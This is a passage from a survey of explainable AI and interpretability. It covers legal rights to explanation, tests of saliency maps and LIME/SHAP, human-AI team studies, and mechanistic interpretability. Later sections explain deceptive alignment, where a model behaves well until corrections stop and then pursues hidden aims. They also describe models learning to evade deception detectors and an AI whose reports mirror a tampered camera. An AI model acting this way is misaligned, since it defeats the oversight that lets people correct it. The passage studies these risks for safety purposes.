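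This would probably be easier to read, and it would force a lender to defend its policy as well as describe it. But a respectable reason can hide the real one, as Lipton saw in college admissions. A bank could cite an applicant's debts and the relevant clause of its lending rules when its model's output had actually depended on their postcode. A judge's written reasons can be insincere too, but a higher court can at least test whether they support the result. A bank's justification is much more useful if somebody has also checked which inputs affect the model's output.

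### The AI Act and its moving dates

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, headed "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making", entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty falls on the organisation that used the system, such as an employer, not on the company that built it.

This right is broader than the GDPR's in that it covers decisions people make based on a system's output, so an organisation can't avoid it by having a human sign off each result. But it applies only to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

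That last limit probably excludes most loans from Article 86. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. But a separate law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, already entitles applicants to an explanation, so Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring. The directive applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision isn't based "solely" on that processing. Lenders must explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

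It is unclear whether Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, is in use yet. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The regulation didn't postpone Article 86, but it did postpone, to 2 December 2027, the rules that determine which systems in the annex count as high-risk. Formally, people have had the right since August 2026, but a company could argue that until December 2027 no systems count as high-risk, so the right applies to none.

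Older systems may be exempt for longer, because the amended Act applies the rules to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this rule means an employer could keep using an unchanged recruitment tool from 2026 and never owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The GDPR still applies in the meantime.

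### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. The requirement applies however the lender made the decision, so it doesn't depend on what "solely" means.

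The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. Such a reason is less useful than a counterfactual, since it doesn't tell applicants how much would have to change for them to be approved.

For scores that add up points, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. In the loan example, income earned the applicant 16 points and debt cost them 7.5. Suppose that the two comparison groups look like this:

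| | Points from income | Points from debt |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 16.0 | −7.5 |
| Average of those who just passed | 16.4 | −6.3 |
| Average of all applicants | 20.0 | −6.6 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 0.4 points behind on income and 1.2 behind on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, they are 4 points behind on income and 0.9 behind on debt, so income is the main reason. The lender can list both factors when there are only two, but if there are thirty and room for four, its choice of method may determine which ones the applicant hears about.

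A neural network has no such table of points, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Lenders can use a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. *We Need Explanation Cards* shows how this can mislead, using a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients, the contribution from age is higher for older ones, which suggests that getting older raises the predicted risk. But raising one patient's age while keeping every other input the same lowered the predicted risk, because the contributions from other inputs changed too. This can't happen with an additive model like the one Caruana used for pneumonia.

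In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular telling lenders that they may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It said that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In September 2023 the Bureau added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. An agency can easily withdraw such guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give the true principal reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

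### Does any of these laws require looking inside?

| Law | Decisions it covers | What people can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including scores that a lender draws strongly on | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit checks that involve automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
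| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusals of credit, however the lender made them | The specific principal reasons |

None of these laws explicitly requires anyone to read a network's weights or activations. A lender can find counterfactuals, and usually the main reasons for a decision, by changing the inputs and watching the output. Lenders can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining decisions by using a model that people can read. Górski reports that banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, although they value readability mainly because it helps their own staff improve the models.

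The case for looking inside a model is strongest where the law requires a true account of how it reached its result. If a lender tells you that €5,000 less debt would have got you the loan, a regulator can check that by running the model once. It is harder to check a claim that the model relied on your debts and not your postcode. The regulator can change the postcode and see whether the score moves, but the model might be inferring much the same thing from your employer, your phone and the shops you use.

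## 2018–2021: experiments on whether explanations are true and useful

From 2018, several teams tested whether explanations of black-box models described the models accurately and whether they helped the people who read them. A regulator can order a lender to give true reasons for refusing a loan, but someone must then check whether those reasons are true.

### Scrambling the network

The simplest saliency maps plot the gradient, or how much each pixel affects the network's score. These maps tend to be speckled and hard to read, so researchers invented other methods that give cleaner pictures.

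In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much saliency maps depended on the network they were meant to explain. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked back, redrawing the maps at each stage. Once all the weights were random, a map that had really explained how the network recognised a junco (a small bird) should have changed drastically.

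In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, though it did no better than guessing on new images. Then they compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
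|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures each pixel's effect on the score | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Measures which regions matter, using the activations of a late layer | The map changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a pixel's effect by its value, or do something close to that | The bird's outline stayed visible, but the pluses and minuses became random |
| Guided backpropagation | Works out the gradient but discards negative values at each layer | The map hardly changed |
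| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | The map hardly changed |

If this result is right, the last two methods are no use for finding faults, because their maps would look much the same whether an X-ray network relied on the word "portable" or not.

Arithmetic explains the mixed result in the middle row. Four neighbouring pixels from a picture of a white digit on a black background might have the values 0, 0, 1 and 0.9. If the trained network's gradients there are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.45. Random gradients of −0.6, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.6 give 0, 0, −0.7 and 0.54. In both cases the background is blank and the digit stands out, because the background pixels are zero. The map looks as if the network had relied on the digit, but most of what people see in it comes from the picture.

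Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. Viewers can easily mistake an outline of a bird for evidence that the network relied on the bird.

Later researchers found problems with the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed this version of the check. The paper still accepts that nobody should debug a model with saliency maps that don't depend on that model.

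The verdict can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures disagreed about one network's built-in map. After the network's weights were randomised, the map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity to the original on a common measure, which suggests a failure. But only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the image was the same as before, about what chance would produce. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a failure on both measures it reports. When it randomised the last three layers of a network, the maps from a new method, SplitLRP, stayed almost identical. Even a method that passes both of Adebayo's tests can tell people nothing they can use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

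### A biased model that looks innocent

Guided backpropagation misled people by accident, but in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) studied how the owner of a biased model could mislead them deliberately.

LIME and SHAP both explain a classifier by testing it on altered records, many of which don't look like real ones. Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier can therefore discriminate against real people while giving unbiased predictions on the altered records. They built classifiers that classified real defendants in the COMPAS data solely by race. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race as important for any of the test cases.

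A regulator therefore shouldn't clear a lender of discrimination because of a LIME explanation, though this doesn't show that LIME is wrong about models whose owners have nothing to hide. The bias remained in the decisions about real people, so the regulator could find it by comparing results for different races, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Changing one entry in a real record, such as a postcode, is safer than changing many at once, as LIME does, but only if the altered record could pass for a real one.

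### The neuron for song titles

Looking inside a network doesn't automatically avoid such mistakes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They used the common method of picking a neuron, finding the sentences that activate it most strongly, and seeing what those sentences have in common.

Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of coats and briefcases.

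Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences for 25 neurons, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets, but in only 14% of the random ones. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. The annotators also found patterns 82% of the time for random directions in the activations, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

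Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that the model gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and have something in common. Each dataset covers only a small part of the language, so these sentences differ from one dataset to another. The team recommends checking any interpretation on several datasets. Some patterns may hold across them, since the team also found directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common.

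Researchers have since disagreed about what counts as an illusion. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that a method of changing activations to test what they represent could produce illusions of its own. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argued that the 2023 definition of an illusion was so broad that it would reject good explanations.

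### The flat with three bathrooms

Even a completely accurate account of a model may not help anyone. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with a model simple enough to show in full, a linear formula for the price of a flat in New York. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance.

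In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side. Four groups saw predictions from a formula that used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two formulas gave the same rounded predictions on almost all the flats, so any difference between the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

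People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which makes it the most interpretable version by Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded standard. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate on ordinary flats, where it did better than they did.

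The researchers ended by asking people to price two unusual flats. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who saw the weights could see why this was too much, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people made better price estimates without the model.

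The same thing happened with 750 new participants when the researchers cut the prices to a tenth, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain the result. The most likely cause is that the weights distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights became better at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared.

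This weakens the argument for using readable models because people can spot their mistakes, but only to a limited extent. Caruana's team found the asthma rule by reading a model and asking doctors about it, before anyone used the model on patients. The participants in these experiments were amateurs looking at one flat after another. A readable model may still be much easier for its developers to fix, even if it doesn't help the people who use its predictions.

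### People and AI in teams

Earlier experiments had seemed more encouraging, because people often made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these experiments the AI was usually much better than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself. But the AI alone got 87.0%, so leaving the decisions entirely to the AI would have been the most accurate option.

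Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI perform better together than either did alone. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They paid bonuses for high scores, and on the review tasks nobody could earn a bonus just by copying the AI.

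One group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words that LIME picked out or phrases that one of the researchers chose. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw LIME's highlights got 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other tasks either.

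Explanations had two effects that roughly cancelled out in the average. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right, but also when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since explaining the AI's answer there made people about five points better at catching its errors, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious. Showing people the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure made them less ready to agree with the AI, but no more accurate overall.

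People still liked the explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw human-written explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

The highlights may have failed because they pointed to words that people could already read. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the explanations gave people little information they didn't already have. It also reanalysed an experiment on deceptive text, where people are bad at knowing what to look for, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

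### DARPA's programme

The largest attempt to make explanations useful was DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which was announced in 2016 and started in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe two typical users: an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a computer's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. These users should be able to find out why the system did something, when it would fail and when to trust it.

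DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still highly accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate the supposed conflict between these aims with a graph, which they call "notional", on which neural networks are accurate but opaque and decision trees are the reverse. Rudin thought the conflict was largely a myth. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA required the teams to test their systems on people, with and without explanations, and to measure performance and trust as well as satisfaction.

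The programme's studies had 12,700 participants in total. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a talk for DARPA, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of understanding them could make performance worse. In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain a system's decisions about collapsed lungs. They were better at predicting the system's diagnosis than at telling whether the lung had collapsed.

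Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. The talk gives no figures for this, so it is weaker evidence than their experiment, but different tasks may also help explain the different results. One of the programme's tools helped people find backdoors in image classifiers, and as of September 2020, people using it did better than automated systems alone. They were looking for faults in a model rather than deciding whether to take its advice.

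### A false hope for doctors?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (November 2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam applied these doubts to medicine. They argued that explanations could help people understand how a system behaves in general, but that current methods were unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient. A doctor looking at a heat map of a scan has to guess which feature of the highlighted area influenced the network's output, and will tend to assume it was the one a doctor would use.

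*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, argued that requiring explanations by regulation would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones, because many of the AI devices that American regulators had cleared were black boxes.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to these and other critics. They accept the point about scans but say it applies much less to medical records. If an explanation says that a prediction depended on a patient's glucose and weight, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. They admit that people misread explanations, but note that researchers constantly misread p-values too, and nobody gives up on statistics because of it.

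Other critics say, as LeCun had, that doctors should rely on clinical trials instead of explanations. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine can use both, and that explanations can improve trials. Trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so it is worth using explanations to discard clinically absurd models first. Explanations can also show which variables to balance between the groups, and raise suspicions worth testing, like the one about asthma that would have made a pneumonia trial much smaller.

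That is a good case for giving explanations to developers and the people who run trials, but a less convincing one for giving them to a doctor who is treating a patient. The reply is right that glucose means more to a doctor than a pixel does, but a doctor who understands what glucose is can still accept a false explanation, or a true explanation of bad advice.

### Have the results held?

In medicine, the evidence since then is mixed. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses with explainable AI. This doesn't clearly contradict the earlier work, because most of the studies compared doctors' performance before and after AI help that could include the AI's answer as well as its explanation. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included saliency maps, but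 this doesn't show that the maps contributed to the improvement.

Studies that separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's advice are less encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looked at 16 experimental conditions with explanations, including some of Bansal's. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. They improved by three percentage points when the researchers collected their judgements and the AI's independently and then combined them.

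Another recent review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones. But sometimes the explanations made clinicians accept wrong advice, and individual clinicians often couldn't tell wrong advice from right.

Explanations in fluent prose haven't solved this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment published in November 2026, they increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people successfully overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is no significant change. To see what this does to accuracy, let a be the share of the AI's advice that is right. Then

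accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice corrected)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy is 0.8 × 69.9 + 0.2 × 40.0 = 63.9% without explanations and 0.8 × 74.6 + 0.2 × 37.7 = 67.2% with them. Accuracy rises by more than three points because people agree with the AI more often, even though they are no better at recognising bad advice. If they always agreed with it, they would score 80%.

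More persuasive explanations may do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's predictions did better than the AI. The share was similar for people who also read neutral explanations but lower for those who read explanations designed to persuade.

### Checking against the model and the task

An explanation has to be checked for both truth and usefulness, because passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. The formula for flat prices was true, but it made people worse at catching a mistake. People can also find a false explanation useful. A heat map, for example, is false if it would look the same for a network with random weights.

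Researchers can test whether an explanation is true to the model by changing the model in a known way and seeing whether the explanation changes to match, or by planting a fault and seeing whether the method finds it. To test whether the explanation helps people do a task, they need to compare people who have it with people who have all the same information except the explanation, including the AI's answer and its confidence. The task should be the one the explanation is meant for, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued. Researchers later applied the same standard to sparse autoencoders, which pick out features inside language models.

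## 2018–2022: looking inside networks for hidden goals

In 2018, Adebayo's team found that some saliency maps hardly depended on the network they were meant to explain. That year, Chris Olah began trying to explain individual neurons by reading their weights, work he did first at Google and then at OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set such work apart from saliency maps. He wanted to know what a network does with the pixels that a saliency map highlights. In his 2020 conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he noted that reverse-engineering a network "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do".

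### Wheels, windows and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks consist of features people can understand, that weights connect these features into "circuits" that carry out small computations, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim.

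One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights show that it looks for windows at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. With invented weights, such a neuron might compute

car = max(0, windows at top + wheels at bottom − windows at bottom − wheels at top − 1)

where each term is 1 if an earlier neuron has detected that part in that place and 0 if not. A car scores 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1. A bicycle has wheels at the bottom but no windows, so it scores 0. An overturned car gets −3, which the neuron replaces with zero. Someone who reads these weights can predict that the neuron will miss overturned cars without having a photograph of one.

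Olah and colleagues tested their interpretations more thoroughly than researchers who had only looked at the inputs that activate a neuron most. For neurons that seemed to detect curves, they generated images that activated the neurons as strongly as possible, and these showed curves. They also drew artificial curves, rotated real examples, and checked which later neurons used the curve neurons' output. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their theory of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original. They admitted that these tests didn't rule out some rare input that activates the neurons for another reason, which matters more when looking for a backdoor than when studying curves.

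Many neurons were harder to understand. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Here is an invented example in which two neurons, A and B, store three features:

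| Picture | A | B | Cat = max(0, A − B) | Dog = max(0, B − A) | Car = max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer can distinguish cats, dogs and cars unless a cat and a dog appear together, which it treats as a car. If that rarely happens, the network uses one fewer neuron and makes few extra errors. But a person who looks only at neuron A can't tell whether it is responding to a cat or a car. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

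*Zoom In* defends the study of circuits as good science and doesn't mention hidden goals. Olah and colleagues compared their work to the discovery of cells under the microscope. They argued that a theory about a circuit can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

### The argument from hidden goals

The safety argument came mainly from people who worried about what more advanced AI might do. It has four steps:

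1. Training rewards a model's behaviour, so different aims that produce the same behaviour do equally well.
2. A model with the wrong aims could behave well for as long as it expects people to correct it.
3. Good behaviour therefore can't show that a model's aims are good.
4. A model would find it harder to disguise its internal computation than its behaviour.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed the first three in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked what would happen if training produced a network that was itself an optimiser, one that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works inside, so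 you can't simply infer it from what the system does.

In one example, developers train a program to find the door in a maze where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward, like the two aims in the video game with the coin. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program might head for the furniture just as skilfully. Testers could discover this by painting a door blue, so the example shows only that they need varied tests.

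A model that understood its situation would be harder to catch. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that runs five times on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it has learned to aim for corner B as often as possible. After each of the first two runs, the developers correct its weights if it went to the wrong corner. They then leave the weights alone. If the robot goes to B on the first run, they will change its aim, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B on the remaining three runs. A robot that knew all this would therefore go to A until training ended and then switch to B. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

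The robot doesn't need to be certain that the corrections will stop. Suppose it expects to run D more times after training and thinks there is a probability q that the developers will leave its weights alone by then. Waiting gets it to B about q × D times on average and going there immediately gets it there once, so waiting is better if

q × D > 1

If three runs are left, q has to be above one third, but if a million are left, as there might be for a widely used model, q only has to be above about one in a million.

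Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behaviour. The model must care about what happens after its weights change, it must know roughly what its training rewards, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. They considered the second condition quite plausible for advanced systems. A model that forecasts technology shares, for example, might read about AI in its data and work out how people train models like itself. They were less sure when training would produce an aim that lasts beyond the next correction. They also assumed that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, and said this assumption needed more study.

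In 2019 all of this was hypothetical. The argument fails at its second step if networks are collections of habits with no lasting aims. But it is still a strong argument against treating good behaviour as proof of alignment, because for that purpose deceptive alignment only has to be possible.

To see how much tests can prove, suppose developers initially give a new model an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of having bad aims that tests would reveal, and a 5% chance of having bad aims that it will hide. If it passes every test, its chance of being safe rises to 80/(80 + 5), or 94%. That's useful, but its chance of hiding bad aims also rises, from 5% to almost 6%. More tests won't change either figure, because a safe model and one that hides bad aims would both pass.

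This contradicts the fourth premise of the argument that results are what matter, which is that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. It also casts doubt on the third premise, that people can recover from failures and learn from them. Hubinger and colleagues cite a scenario in which many deceptive systems fail together, perhaps during a war or natural disaster, and the world can't recover.

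### Would the inside be harder to fake?

A model that can fool testers might also fool people who read its activations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, gave a reason to doubt that it would in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Training gives a model feedback on its outputs but none on how it represents its thoughts internally. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts without them noticing.

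Others in a discussion group he ran thought this might be easier than it sounds. A person who knew about the aliens might develop harmless-looking habits of thought that lead to the right lie at the right moment, without thinking about lying at the time. A model could perhaps do the same.

If Nanda is right, even a fairly crude tool would be valuable. Suppose it flags 70% of models that hide bad aims and 10% of safe ones. In the example above, a model that passes every test and isn't flagged has a 2% chance of hiding bad aims, down from almost 6%. But if the tool is no more likely to flag a model that hides bad aims than a safe one, it is as uninformative as another test.

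Nanda's reason also stops applying if developers use the tool in training. If they penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model does get feedback on its internal computation, and training may teach it to evade the detector instead of to stop deceiving. Nanda therefore expected such tools to break if used this way. Some of the group disagreed and thought early use could steer training away from deceptive models before they became sophisticated enough to evade the detector. Hubinger and colleagues had identified the underlying difficulty, which is that the training process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

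### What Olah hoped interpretability would do

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described how Olah connected his work to safety. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) Olah called the account "pretty accurate" in a comment underneath. Hubinger lists four benefits, in Olah's order of importance.

The main way interpretability could improve safety was by catching problems before deployment. Developers could inspect a finished model, then throw it away and train another if it had learned the wrong thing. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to find the change by examining the network's internals, without seeing its mistakes.

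Hubinger added that auditing would help a lot as long as the AI wasn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. So in 2019, the main safety benefit claimed for Olah's research was finding faults like a preference for red doors. This was close to the original aim of LIME, which had exposed the classifier that looked for snow. The claim that interpretability could catch a deceptive AI became more prominent later.

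Olah also hoped that people would design models deliberately, rather than trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored best, as researchers mostly did. If they understood why a model worked, they might also understand when it would fail. Olah compared this to bridge building, where people who have only seen builders pile up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge, they will notice when nobody has analysed one. Rahimi had wanted something similar when he compared machine learning to alchemy.

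Understanding a model could also let people give feedback on how it reached its answer, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that such feedback might produce models that only look right to whoever is checking.

The least likely benefit was what Olah's colleague Nick Cammarata named "microscope AI". People would train an AI to make predictions, look inside it to learn what it knew, and then act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the AI act in the world. It would be like seeing everything Google Translate has learned about language, instead of just its translations. Olah doubted that this could compete with systems that act. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post on the same forum, pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them.

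Deliberate design might also help people build powerful AI sooner, which many safety researchers wanted to avoid. Olah accepted this but thought the benefits would be greater. He also thought the danger was some way off, because trial and error was so hard to beat. His team had studied InceptionV1 closely enough to see where adding neurons for recognising three-dimensional curves might help, but somebody else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that progress can come before understanding.

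It was also unclear whether anyone could understand a large model at all. Olah thought a full description of one might be as long as an operating system's code, but that people could still read it. He had found that better image classifiers had clearer features, and guessed that features would keep getting clearer until models reached about human level and started using concepts unfamiliar to us. Filan thought the evidence for this was weak, and didn't expect a method that relied on inspecting neurons by hand to work on much larger networks.

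### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows. This problem can arise even if the model has no hidden aims. The non-profit Alignment Research Center published their work as *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

In their example, an AI called SmartVault controls a building that protects a diamond. For each possible plan, it predicts what the security camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. People give top ratings both to a plan that leaves the diamond in place and to one in which a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

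To predict the second video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer. But two quite different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" answers with what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

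| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable training answers only for cases like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answer. Training will even favour the human simulator if people make mistakes. If they mislabel 100 out of 10,000 training cases, the simulator copies the mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator's answers differ from 100 of them.

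This challenges the first premise of the results argument, that people can measure the outcome they care about. Christiano and colleagues agree that it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras. But they don't want to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to be guarding it, and they think a capable enough system might get round them all.

They reject a training method if they can describe any coherent case in which it would fail, however unlikely, though a developer might reasonably use a method that usually works. The example still shows what looking inside could add, because the two reporters give the same answers in training but only one uses the AI's own record of where the diamond is. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center again tried to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions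 that it will only appear to stay.

### Nineteen reasons

By 2022 safety researchers had so many arguments for interpretability that Nanda collected 19 of them, several from Hubinger's post. He called them theories of impact, meaning accounts of how the research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He wrote the list in one to three hours and asked his discussion group to rate each item out of ten. These six came top:

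1. Helping other safety research by showing why a model gives bad answers
2. Checking a model for deception
3. Checking a finished model for misalignment in general
4. Finding real examples of dangers that so far exist only in theory, or evidence against them
5. Checking each stage when people use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones
6. Noticing misalignment during training, before a model is able to hide it

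Nanda warned people not to take the ratings seriously. Checking a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated items. He thought checking for deception might be easier than a full audit, because researchers might find signs of it by examining random parts of a model. The group gave its lowest ratings to helping regulators and to helping rival developers trust each other. One entry was the question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to see how understanding these systems could fail to help.

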